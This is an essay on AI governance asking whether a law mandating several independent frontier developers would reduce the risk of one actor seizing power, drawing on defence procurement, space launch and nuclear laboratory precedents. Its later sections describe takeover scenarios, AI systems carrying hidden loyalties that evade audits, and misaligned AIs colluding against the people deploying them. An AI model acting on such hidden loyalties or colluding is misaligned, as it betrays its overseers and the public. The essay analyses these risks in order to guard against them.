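# Would Requiring Several Independent AI Developers by Law Reduce the Risk of Control by One Actor?

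## Single-actor risk and the idea of requiring several developers

Only a handful of organisations, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some researchers fear that one of these developers, or a government or small group that controls its systems, could use them to gain power that nobody else can check. One proposed safeguard is a law that would maintain several independent developers and put them all under shared public oversight.

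### Three dangers that pull against one another

Single-actor risk is the chance that one person, company, government or small group gains control through AI that nobody else can check or reverse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, examines an extreme version, in which one person or a few people seize a state. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. The study argues that AI systems able to do those jobs, and loyal to one person, would end that dependence. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts at work such as weapons development and strategic planning, which Forethought regarded in 2025 as far beyond the systems of the day. It argues that a sole frontier project makes a coup significantly more likely, but that even if several companies were equally capable, an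 executive or senior official could use their position to seize power.

The definition is narrower than "concentration of power" as people often use the phrase. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, includes the unequal distribution of benefits and growing social inequality under power centralisation, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces its wording. If a company grew very rich from AI and widened inequality, but courts, voters and competitors could still restrain it, that would be serious but not single-actor risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might lead to catastrophe, similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

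Loss of control is a different danger from control by one actor. It occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a malfunction and treats malicious use separately. Control by one actor does not require a malfunction, since the system may do exactly what its owner wants. However, both can happen in the same case. Forethought describes a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to obey, succeeds for a while, and then loses power to the systems.

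The number of developers also affects how far dangerous capabilities spread. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, the harm depends on how many people can use it and whether its safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

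A measure that lowers one of these dangers can easily raise another. If a government keeps several companies at the same level of capability, none of them can overpower the rest, so single-actor risk falls. But loss of control becomes more likely, because a tighter race leaves less slack for alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) and control (containing them if they do not), as Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?*.

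Or suppose a leading company publishes its best model for anyone to download. The company then has less power over its customers, who no longer depend on it, but anyone can run the model without its safeguards.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would leave a few executives as the only people with access to the strongest systems. It also would not solve the problem of controlling the models. Mills attributes some of the industry's most alarming incidents to unreleased models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra would instead require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would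 reduce exclusive access but give more people access to stronger capabilities.

### The frontier in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. In June 2026, Cotra said that they were within a few months of one another on the relevant measures and had been for about two years. By late November, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) was calling the frontier "a two-horse race" in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, with Anthropic and OpenAI level on model score. Using a wider definition, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, counted five to ten firms producing frontier systems in the United States alone.

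These counts differ mainly in how close to the top a company must be to be included, and a statute would have to specify this. If the law required at least three developers, Cotra's count would exactly meet the minimum, Parekh's would fall short, and the Carnegie Endowment's would be high enough that several companies could fail or merge without breaking the law.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the three leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models on a widely used index of model quality were closed on 1 September 2026, and the next four were open. Estimates of the time lag between closed and open models vary with the measure used.

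| Source | What it compares | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, on the same date | 177 days |
| Mozilla, citing the research group Epoch AI | Open models on average, general capability | about 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

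Judging by these figures, open-weight developers are close enough to matter for the spread of capabilities. It is less clear whether they should count towards the required minimum, because some of the strongest are Chinese, and an American or European law could not keep those developers in business or easily subject them to inspection.

Public rankings also leave out the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased systems that, according to Mills's sources, are far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published charts of the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported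 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts mark three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a forum post on Kaplan's article, Lifland (2026) points to an internal model that scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Lifland takes to be the best model on public sale. Lifland compares the difference to the step between two recent Claude releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes a similar gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model in the company's published measurements.

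One company may have more capable AI than another even if their public products look equally capable, and a regulator who relied on released products could not tell.

### What the law would contain

The proposal is a plurality requirement, a legal rule that requires, or acts to preserve, at least a set number of independent developers or suppliers. The phrase "acts to preserve" matters because a government can block a merger or decline to fold every company into a national project, but it cannot order a company to make the discoveries that would keep it at the frontier. Cotra thinks it would be difficult to keep several companies level with any precision. Forethought more modestly recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and avoid a centralised project, meaning a single organisation that does all frontier development in its territory, unless they need one to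 reduce other risks. Buying from several providers protects a government from dependence on one supplier, but it does not guarantee that several developers will survive.

Any law requiring a minimum number of frontier developers also needs a way to tell who is at the frontier, and the obvious measures have faults. The simplest is the computing power used in training. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less (reported by 机器之心). A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed those models.

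OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Kaplan values the measure for research but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare across companies because each company uses different training data and divides text into units differently. Legislators who wanted to require "at least three frontier developers" by law would therefore have no agreed way to count them at present.

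The second element is a test of independence. Forethought's wording is "multiple independent providers", and a statute would have to say what makes a provider independent. For single-actor risk, the useful definition of an independent developer is one whose owners, management, computing supply and models are separate enough that one actor cannot direct or disable it together with its rivals. Two companies would fail the test if the same shareholder controlled both boards, or if both rented their chips from a cloud provider that could switch them off. A company that sold a modified copy of a rival's model would also fail, because the copy might carry the original's hidden faults. Different product names do not guarantee different models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and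 is open to all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Buying both would therefore not protect an agency against a fault in the underlying model.

Separate ownership may not be enough to make AI developers independent, since rivals may all rely on the same few suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make an antimonopoly case for governing AI that addresses more than single-actor risk. They find high concentration at several layers of the industry, which runs from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and conclude that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust suits brought after the damage.

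The last part of the proposal is shared oversight, meaning public rules and inspections that bind every frontier developer alike, with authority divided among several bodies. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers inspections. It has the government provide assurance at first, because no market in independent private assurance exists yet. Approved private assurers could gradually take over, but the government would always keep the authority to act if they failed. The proposal goes further than ARI's plan by dividing authority, because an inspector with power over every developer could itself become the single actor. Forethought's call for technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive is a step in this direction.

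A web search in December 2026 found no law in any jurisdiction setting a minimum number of frontier developers, though one search can miss a statute. Legal requirements for oversight are somewhat further along. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

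### Where the positions part

One position is that several developers are safer than one because each can check the others. Another is that a single closely supervised project should do all frontier work, or that nobody should. Some of the insiders in Mills's report want companies to stop training new models entirely. A third position is to keep several developers but bind them all to the same limits on development.

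Pachocki and Kaplan are both working towards shared limits, though OpenAI's proposal is weaker than a law. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits for itself and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. A company that broke its promise could still get ahead of those that kept theirs.

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

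- Does competition make developers careless? Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety effort because each fears being overtaken. If customers, staff or regulators reward caution, competition could have the opposite effect.
- Could rivals detect and stop a leader? Cotra expects that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a vast difference in capability, and the other companies would then be no check at all.
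- Are developers that look separate independent in fact? Besides common owners and suppliers, there is the matter of how they train their models. Cotra raises the possibility that AI systems on opposing sides, trained in broadly similar ways and both misaligned, might cooperate against the people who deployed them.
- Would the overseer become the danger? A government that can inspect and halt every developer may also be able to direct them, and Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

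## How existing law requires or protects a second supplier

The United States has long tried to avoid depending on a single supplier, especially in defence. Officials can block a merger, split orders between companies, exclude the leading company from a contract so that another survives, or require systems they can replace. They usually do this to lower prices or secure supply, not to stop a supplier from overpowering its rivals or the state. We can therefore learn more from these laws about how to write and run a plurality requirement than about whether it would reduce the risk of control by one actor.

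### Blocking mergers

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, forbids combinations that may substantially lessen competition. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews a merger, its staff define the market, count the suppliers in it and ask whether new companies could soon replace the lost competition. *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation* (Moiseyev, 2006), a letter from the FTC's staff to the Pentagon, explained that under the test then in use, a merger raised less concern if new entrants were likely to have a significant effect on the market within two years. In AI, two years is long enough that a merged developer might build a lead that new entrants could not close.

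The FTC could go to court to stop two frontier developers from merging, but it could do nothing if one of them ran out of money, stopped training new models or fell a year behind. Wheeler, in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Merger control is weakest in that situation because American merger guidelines recognise a "failing firm" defence, which lets a company buy a rival that is about to collapse and has no other suitable buyer. Even if regulators blocked such a purchase, the failing developer would close.

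### Choosing who gets the contract

A government has more influence as a customer. Under 10 U.S.C. 3203, a section of the U.S. Code that covers military purchasing, the head of an agency may hold a competition and exclude a particular company from it in order to establish or maintain another source of supply. The agency head must first find that the exclusion would do one of the following:

- maintain or increase competition and probably reduce overall costs
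- keep a supplier available for a national emergency or industrial mobilisation
- maintain essential research capability at a university, another nonprofit or a federally funded research centre
- ensure a continuous, reliable supply
- meet projected needs, where demand has been high in the past
- meet a critical need for medical, safety or emergency supplies.

If one developer supplied most of the Pentagon's AI and the runner-up was close to giving up, the Pentagon could exclude the leader from its next competition. It would probably get a weaker system, but the runner-up would get the income. The next section of the code, 3204, allows an agency to award a contract to a chosen company without any competition if that is necessary to keep a supplier available for an emergency or for mobilisation.

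Neither power requires an agency to use more than one supplier, because both are optional. An agency also cannot make the finding under section 3203 for a whole class of purchases. Officials would have to justify each exclusion separately, so they could not use the section to bar every developer from holding more than half of all military AI contracts. The research ground would not help a commercial developer, since it covers only nonprofit and federally funded institutions.

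A government's power as a buyer also depends on how much the supplier needs its business. The Pentagon can keep a rocket company in business because it is the main buyer of certain launches. Frontier AI developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so a military contract alone is unlikely to keep one of them at the frontier.

### The Pentagon's AI suppliers

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the US defence undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the military would never again rely on a single AI vendor. Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports that the Pentagon had depended on Anthropic, with which it was by then in a legal dispute, and had since made deals with eight leading developers. Michael said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, so the Pentagon could not simply switch on others when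 it needed them.

A second supplier is of little use unless the customer can switch to it. Rand Waldron, a vice president at the cloud company Oracle, told reporters that defence officials were asking cloud providers to make their services connect with one another, and that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers. Waldron also expects different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, managing supply chains or selecting targets. That could undermine the policy, because if each of the four developers handles a different job, the Pentagon has no substitute for any of them.

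Michael's promise is also only a policy. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence acts, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 strengthened the promise. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". That phrase does not specify how many vendors, and a later president could revoke the memorandum.

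Representative Jacobs introduced the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 3434, and its Senate counterpart is S. 1775. The House bill would require a competitive award for every Pentagon purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models (general-purpose AI models). The competitions would have to favour modular systems, whose parts a customer can replace separately. They would also have to favour technology that lets customers move data and programs between clouds, unless this was infeasible or seriously endangered national security. Developers could not use government data to improve their commercial products without permission, though officials could grant exemptions from the data rules for national security. The military's most senior officer would report to Congress every year for five years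 on competition and concentration in AI.

These duties would make it easier to change suppliers, but the bill sets no minimum number of suppliers, so one developer could win every competition. The bill's definition of a foundation model is also too broad to single out frontier models, because it covers general-purpose models with as few as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. A web search in December 2026 found no record that either chamber had passed its version. The bill will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the current term ends in January 2027.

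On AI, the defence act for 2026, which became law, mostly deals with how the government assesses the systems it buys. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and guidelines for buying future ones, and section 1513 requires security standards that will extend to AI contractors. Section 1535 creates a committee to plan for much more advanced AI. Section 6602, which applies to the intelligence agencies, comes closest to a second-supplier rule. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, explains that this section directs the agencies to write model contract terms that favour interoperability and reduce dependence on a vendor's proprietary information, but does not oblige anyone to use those terms.

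Toh also objects to two changes that would make it harder to judge what suppliers charge. Section 1804 requires companies to certify their cost data only on contracts above $10 million, up from $2 million, and section 1826 exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors, a category that would include many technology firms. A government paying to keep a second developer in business would want that information. Basumallik and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 act included provisions to promote competition in AI purchasing, though negotiators could still change them.

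### Space launch: two rockets, then two companies

The closest American precedent for requiring more than one supplier is in space launch. Since November 2003, 10 U.S.C. 2273 has made it national policy to ensure that the country can launch its national security satellites whenever it needs to. The president must, "to the maximum extent practicable", provide resources and policy guidance to sustain "at least two space launch vehicles (or families of space launch vehicles)" able to carry any satellite that the defence secretary or the intelligence director designates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that Congress funds the military's launch programme to meet this mandate.

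The statute requires more than one type of rocket, but the same company can make them all. This made little difference when Congress passed the law, because Boeing made the Delta IV and Lockheed Martin made the Atlas V. According to Moiseyev's letter, the Pentagon planned to keep both by dividing launches between the two companies without a price competition and paying them nearly $550 million a year in infrastructure subsidies.

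In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed agreed to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The companies claimed this could save the government about $150 million a year. Moiseyev wrote in July 2006 that the venture would "unambiguously" create a monopoly, and that the government was unlikely to receive much of the savings without a competitor to force prices down. Before the venture, each company had a reason to improve its rockets even with guaranteed orders, because the Pentagon could shift future launches to the company with the better rockets.

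The Pentagon wanted the merger anyway. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006), the Pentagon reasoned that a single workforce would launch more often and so make fewer mistakes, and that each rocket could adopt the other's technical improvements. (Sharing improvements might also make the rockets more alike, and so more likely to share a fault.) The FTC gave the Pentagon's opinion "a great deal of weight" and let the merger go ahead in October 2006.

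Its consent order required ULA to treat all satellite makers equally, and required ULA's parent companies to consider other launch companies fairly when bidding to deliver a satellite in orbit. The companies also had to keep outsiders' confidential information separate. The order was not meant to restore the lost competition. A compliance officer could interview staff, inspect facilities and demand documents, but was appointed by the defence secretary, whose department had supported the merger.

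Both rockets kept flying, so the country still had its two families of launch vehicles. If a fault stopped the Atlas, the Delta could take over. But one management now set the terms for both. An AI law that required "two frontier models" would have the same gap, since one developer could supply both.

The Pentagon then bought launches from a single provider from 2006 to 2013, according to *The Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Competitive Procurement*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Senate Hearing 113-762* notes that the Air Force's budget for an average of six launches a year grew by 60 percent between 2011 and 2014. The programme's unit costs rose by 222 percent over two decades, according to GAO estimates reported by SpaceNews. The monopoly cannot be blamed for all of the increase, because the two decades include years before the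 merger and after the monopoly ended, and costs rose for many reasons, according to the Senate hearing.

SpaceX eventually ended the monopoly. In 2006 the FTC had thought the company's entry uncertain, and noted that government customers would want several successful launches before buying. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, SpaceX later sued the Air Force, then dropped the suit in January 2015 after the two sides reached an agreement. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket on 26 May 2015. *U.S. Air Force certifies SpaceX for national security launches* (Shalal, 2015) describes the two years of discussions, reviews and legal disputes that preceded the decision. Certification cost the Air Force more than $60 million and occupied 150 people. According to GPS World, it involved 125 criteria, three demonstration flights and 700 audits.

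On 27 April 2016 the Air Force awarded SpaceX an $82.7 million contract to launch a navigation satellite. It was the first national security launch contract in ten years that did not go to ULA, according to Inside Defense. The general in charge said the price was about 40 percent below the government's estimate for earlier missions, which implies an estimate of around $138 million. Fortune (2016) reported that ULA was already responding by cutting the price of an Atlas launch to less than $100 million, and that it planned to eliminate 875 jobs and drop the expensive Delta IV. Without the Delta IV, the country's second family of rockets would have to come from another company.

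Competition lowered prices but also left the government with less information about its suppliers. The GAO found that the Air Force's switch to fixed-price commercial contracts would give it significantly less insight into costs and performance than its existing contract with ULA did. The Air Force considered the remaining information sufficient. The same tradeoff would be a poor one for AI, where the aim is to inspect developers as well as to keep several of them.

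Congress and the military then looked for a third provider. In August 2020, SpaceX and ULA won contracts to share more than 30 launches (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). A law passed in January 2021 required the Air Force to fund technology development, with up to $90 million that year, so that at least three providers would be likely to compete in the next round. Blue Origin joined the other two in April 2025, when the Space Force awarded the three companies $13.5 billion in contracts (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). Two start-ups gained the right to compete in July 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*, Defense One).

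By November 2026 the United States was close to having only one supplier in practice, although on paper it had more than the statute requires. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) lists the problems. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on the launchpad in May, before it had completed its certification flights. ULA's new rocket, the Vulcan, stopped flying national security missions in February because of a booster problem. In October the Space Force moved six launches from the Vulcan to SpaceX, as SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reports. On 15 November the Vulcan failed on a commercial mission, which Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* calls the first mission ULA had ever lost. SpaceX plans to scale down the Falcon 9 in favour of Starship, a much larger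 rocket that it seems to have designed mainly for its own satellites.

The Space Force said it was confident that its providers could fly its missions in the coming months, but new entrants are unlikely to help quickly. Quilty Space, a market research firm that Novelly cites, found that established rocket makers typically missed their first launch date by two to four years, and that new providers averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years.

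The launch policy helped produce a real second company, but this took more than a decade after the statute and depended on an entrant the government had not planned for. The policy has been less successful at ensuring that a second company can take over at short notice.

### Two laboratories, one owner

In the American nuclear weapons program, the suppliers are separate but have the same owner. The federal government owns the two laboratories that design the warheads, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts. Since 2002, federal law has required the head of each laboratory to assess every year the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons that laboratory is responsible for. According to CustomsMobile, the law was formerly 50 U.S.C. 2525 and is now section 6117 of title 10.

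The current text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for two kinds of outside check. Each laboratory must set up a "red team", including experts from both of the others, to challenge its assessment and give the findings to its head. The government may also choose to have a warhead reviewed more thoroughly by a "dual validation team" of experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for it. This team has access to all the surveillance and underground test data, and must do its own calculations and experiments.

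The law also makes it difficult to withhold the red team's findings from Congress. Each laboratory head must summarise them in an annual report. The defence and energy secretaries may add comments, but must send the report unchanged to the president by 1 February. The president must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If the president does not, the laboratory heads and the commander of US Strategic Command, who makes a separate assessment, must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by the end of the month.

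A similar rule for AI could have one developer's experts test another's models, with full access to the training data. They might find faults that the original team missed, or a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve one person or group. A centralised project could also do this by keeping two separate teams. But the two laboratories would fail the test of independence for single-actor risk, because the government owns and can direct both. Their reviews help the government catch a laboratory's mistakes but do little to protect anyone else from the government.

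### What an AI rule would have to specify

The merger that created ULA shows why a drafter should first define "developer". The law should count organisations, not models or model families, and should treat two organisations under the same control as one. It would also have to say whether foreign developers count, since American officials have little power over Chinese ones. This question does not arise for space launch, because federal law and security needs oblige the government to buy from domestic companies.

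The law must also specify how far a developer may trail the leader and still count. Under the launch statute, a rocket counts if it can carry any designated national security satellite, even if a rival's is cheaper or larger. This works because satellites change slowly. An AI model that could do every important job in January may be far weaker than the leader's by December. A maximum lag in months would move with the frontier, but someone would have to measure it, taking unreleased models into account. A better test for single-actor risk might be whether the second developer's systems could detect and resist an attack by the leader's. Launch rules contain no similar requirement for a second rocket, which only has to replace the first.

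An AI law would need someone to test whether developers are independent, and the precedents suggest that this should not be the main customer. The Pentagon was a poor judge of whether ULA should exist because it had its own reasons to want one supplier, although the Air Force was well placed to judge whether a Falcon 9 would fly. The law could give the decision to a body that neither buys from the developers nor funds them. This body could have the same access to data as the weapons reviewers and the same duty to send its findings to the legislature unchanged. It would need to check for shared investors and chip suppliers as well as common ownership. The review of SpaceX took about two years, and a developer may replace its models several times in that period, so the body would have to approve the organisation and then check each important model more briefly.

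Taxpayers have funded the launch programme through direct subsidies, development grants and guaranteed orders, and keeping a developer at the AI frontier would cost far more than keeping a rocket in production. A levy on the leading developers could cover part of the cost, though they would then be funding their own competitors. Whoever pays also gains influence over the developer. If a developer would go bankrupt without one government's orders, that government can probably direct it, in which case it no longer qualifies as independent. Drafters could reduce this problem by setting the payments in advance by formula, so that no official could withhold them as a punishment.

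Finally, the law needs a plan for when a developer drops out, whether through bankruptcy, a merger, a serious safety failure or a decision to stop making frontier models. The launch statute has no such plan beyond the president's general duty to provide resources. When the Vulcan had problems, the Space Force gave more work to SpaceX, which was sensible for the satellites but made the Space Force more dependent on one company. An AI law could require developers to give notice before they leave, and could transfer a failing developer's models and staff to a new owner instead of a rival. It would also have to specify whether the remaining developers may keep training stronger models while there are fewer of them than the law requires. Letting them continue would benefit the leader whenever a competitor fails, but making them pause would allow one developer to stop the whole industry by closing.

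## The case that several developers check one another

The launch and weapons rules protect a government when a supplier fails or makes a mistake. To prevent a takeover, a second developer must also notice what the first is doing and be able to resist. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups gives the most detailed account of how such a takeover could happen. It describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power: AI workforces that obey a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

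### AI workforces that obey a leader

Suppose a president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to put the president's orders above the law. Forethought expects a demand for such systems to look legitimate, because a head of state often formally commands the armed forces. Officers may also prefer a system that follows orders to one that judges for itself whether an order is legal.

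If one developer supplies every system, the president has to win over only one company. With two, the second company's executives may refuse, its staff may leak the demand, or its contract may forbid such training. A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. If the second company refuses, part of the army will still refuse unlawful orders. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, but only where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

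A second developer helps less against this danger than against the other two. The president is a customer of both companies and can make the same demand of each, or drop the one that refuses. Competition for contracts might help the president find a company that agrees. Forethought therefore also recommends a rule that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, however many suppliers there are.

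### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is harder to oppose because nobody knows it is there. In the scenario that worries Forethought most, the head of an AI company replaces its researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to the executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to the models it builds. Eventually the company sells one of these models to the military, where it passes every test and waits for instructions. No other human needs to know about the loyalty. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this unnoticed because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object, though automating the research would remove those people.

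A second developer could interrupt this sequence before the sale. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs to know the latest methods of hiding one, and needs AI about as capable as the model it is examining. If there is only one frontier project, nobody outside it is qualified to audit it. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty. A rival has its own systems and experts, and would gain customers by exposing a competitor.

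To find a hidden loyalty in a developer's model, a rival would need access to more than the finished product. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician and found that questioning the models from outside rarely exposed the loyalty, but checking the training data did. Since no company will willingly show its training data to a competitor, a law would probably have to appoint an independent auditor and let that auditor use the rival's models.

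Two defences remain if the audit fails. One developer's systems can monitor another's while both are in use, and the military can divide its orders so that no single supplier's weapons would be enough for a coup, which Forethought calls "balance of production". Dividing orders among several drone manufacturers fails if they all design their drones with the same developer's AI, because that developer could corrupt every drone. Forethought therefore wants different companies to build the weapons and different AI projects to provide the systems that design and pilot them.

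### Exclusive access

A small group could also seize power without any AI in the army if it had far better AI than everyone else. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought, like Cotra, expects such delays to matter far more once AI speeds up AI research. Fewer people inside the company could have access too, as AI systems replace the researchers who now use the best models.

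In one of its scenarios, a company automates all its work and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones and uses the drones against military and government leaders. In another, a president with sole access to the best hacking tools takes control of the military's robots.

A rival with similarly capable models could find many of the same security flaws first and help the government fix them. It could also tell officials what a company with such models might be able to build, so they knew what to look for. If AI from two projects designed the military's systems, those systems would probably share fewer flaws, and one attack would disable fewer of them. Competition for customers would also push both companies to sell good models sooner, giving outsiders better ways to defend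 themselves.

None of this would make a company sell its most dangerous capabilities, and Forethought does not want companies to sell them to the public. It proposes giving auditors, safety institutes, and the executive and legislative branches access to these capabilities, and having several parties monitor their use. A rival would make it harder for a few executives who controlled a company to overpower everyone outside it, but would not prevent them from gaining that control.

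The three dangers reinforce one another. Forethought imagines the director of a national project replacing the human staff with obedient AI, consulting an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and then planting a secret loyalty in every later system. Outside organisations test the systems but miss the loyalty because the project is so far ahead of them, and military robots eventually surround the White House on the director's orders. A second, equally advanced developer might have found the loyalty.

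### One Western project or several

Some people want to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares this with keeping several projects.

A merger would give one organisation more computing power and staff than any of its predecessors had, and would remove many of the checks they faced. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing or a commercial reason to expose it. The merged organisation would also have less reason to sell its best tools quickly and cheaply, or to prove that they served users rather than the developer. Hadshar and Davidson think worse access to these tools would seriously disempower the rest of the world, because they are considering systems far more useful than today's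 chatbots.

A sole project would also be closer to the government. The president has limited time and can work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and both it and the government would lose some of their independence.

The designers of a single project could try to replace the restraints lost with competition. The project might have to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could limit its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Customers can leave a company with rivals if its products stop being good, even if no official acts. If a sole project stopped licensing its models, someone would have to force it to resume,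 because customers would have no alternative. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge power.

This contrast is less sharp for a plurality requirement, because the competition would itself depend partly on policy. A government could repeal the law or approve a merger, as the FTC did with the two American rocket makers. But it would have to do so openly, and a company being forced to merge would have strong reason to fight.

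Hadshar and Davidson think competition might last without a law. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. But Forethought's later coups study compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because developing a model costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs little, and it predicts that the number of frontier projects will fall. If that is right, rivals will need legal protection to survive and keep checking one another.

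Hadshar and Davidson suggest two rules to stop a leading developer from pulling too far ahead. One would require the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The other would require it to sell other developers the weights, or internal numbers, of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, where "effective" means adjusted for better algorithms. A rival with the weights could run and modify the model on its own, and the leader could not later cut it off.

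They hold their conclusion tentatively. They call the overall effect of a merger very unclear, and their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They accept that it would reduce racing among Western companies and might improve security, but think regulation could achieve much of this with several projects. They also list ways they could be wrong:

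- Regulators might fail to restrain a race between companies.
- China might not speed up in response to a Western merger, in which case the merger could give the United States a longer lead and more time for safety.
- Only a single project might be able to protect its models from theft.
- Someone might design a single project with safeguards that hold.
- The danger from misaligned AI, or from the spread of catastrophic weapons, might outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

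The last of these may be the most important. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled the tradeoff. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe.

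### What if the right people are in charge?

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, argues that choosing good leaders for a single project would not solve the problem. The title refers to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt allows that a single project may still be the best option available.

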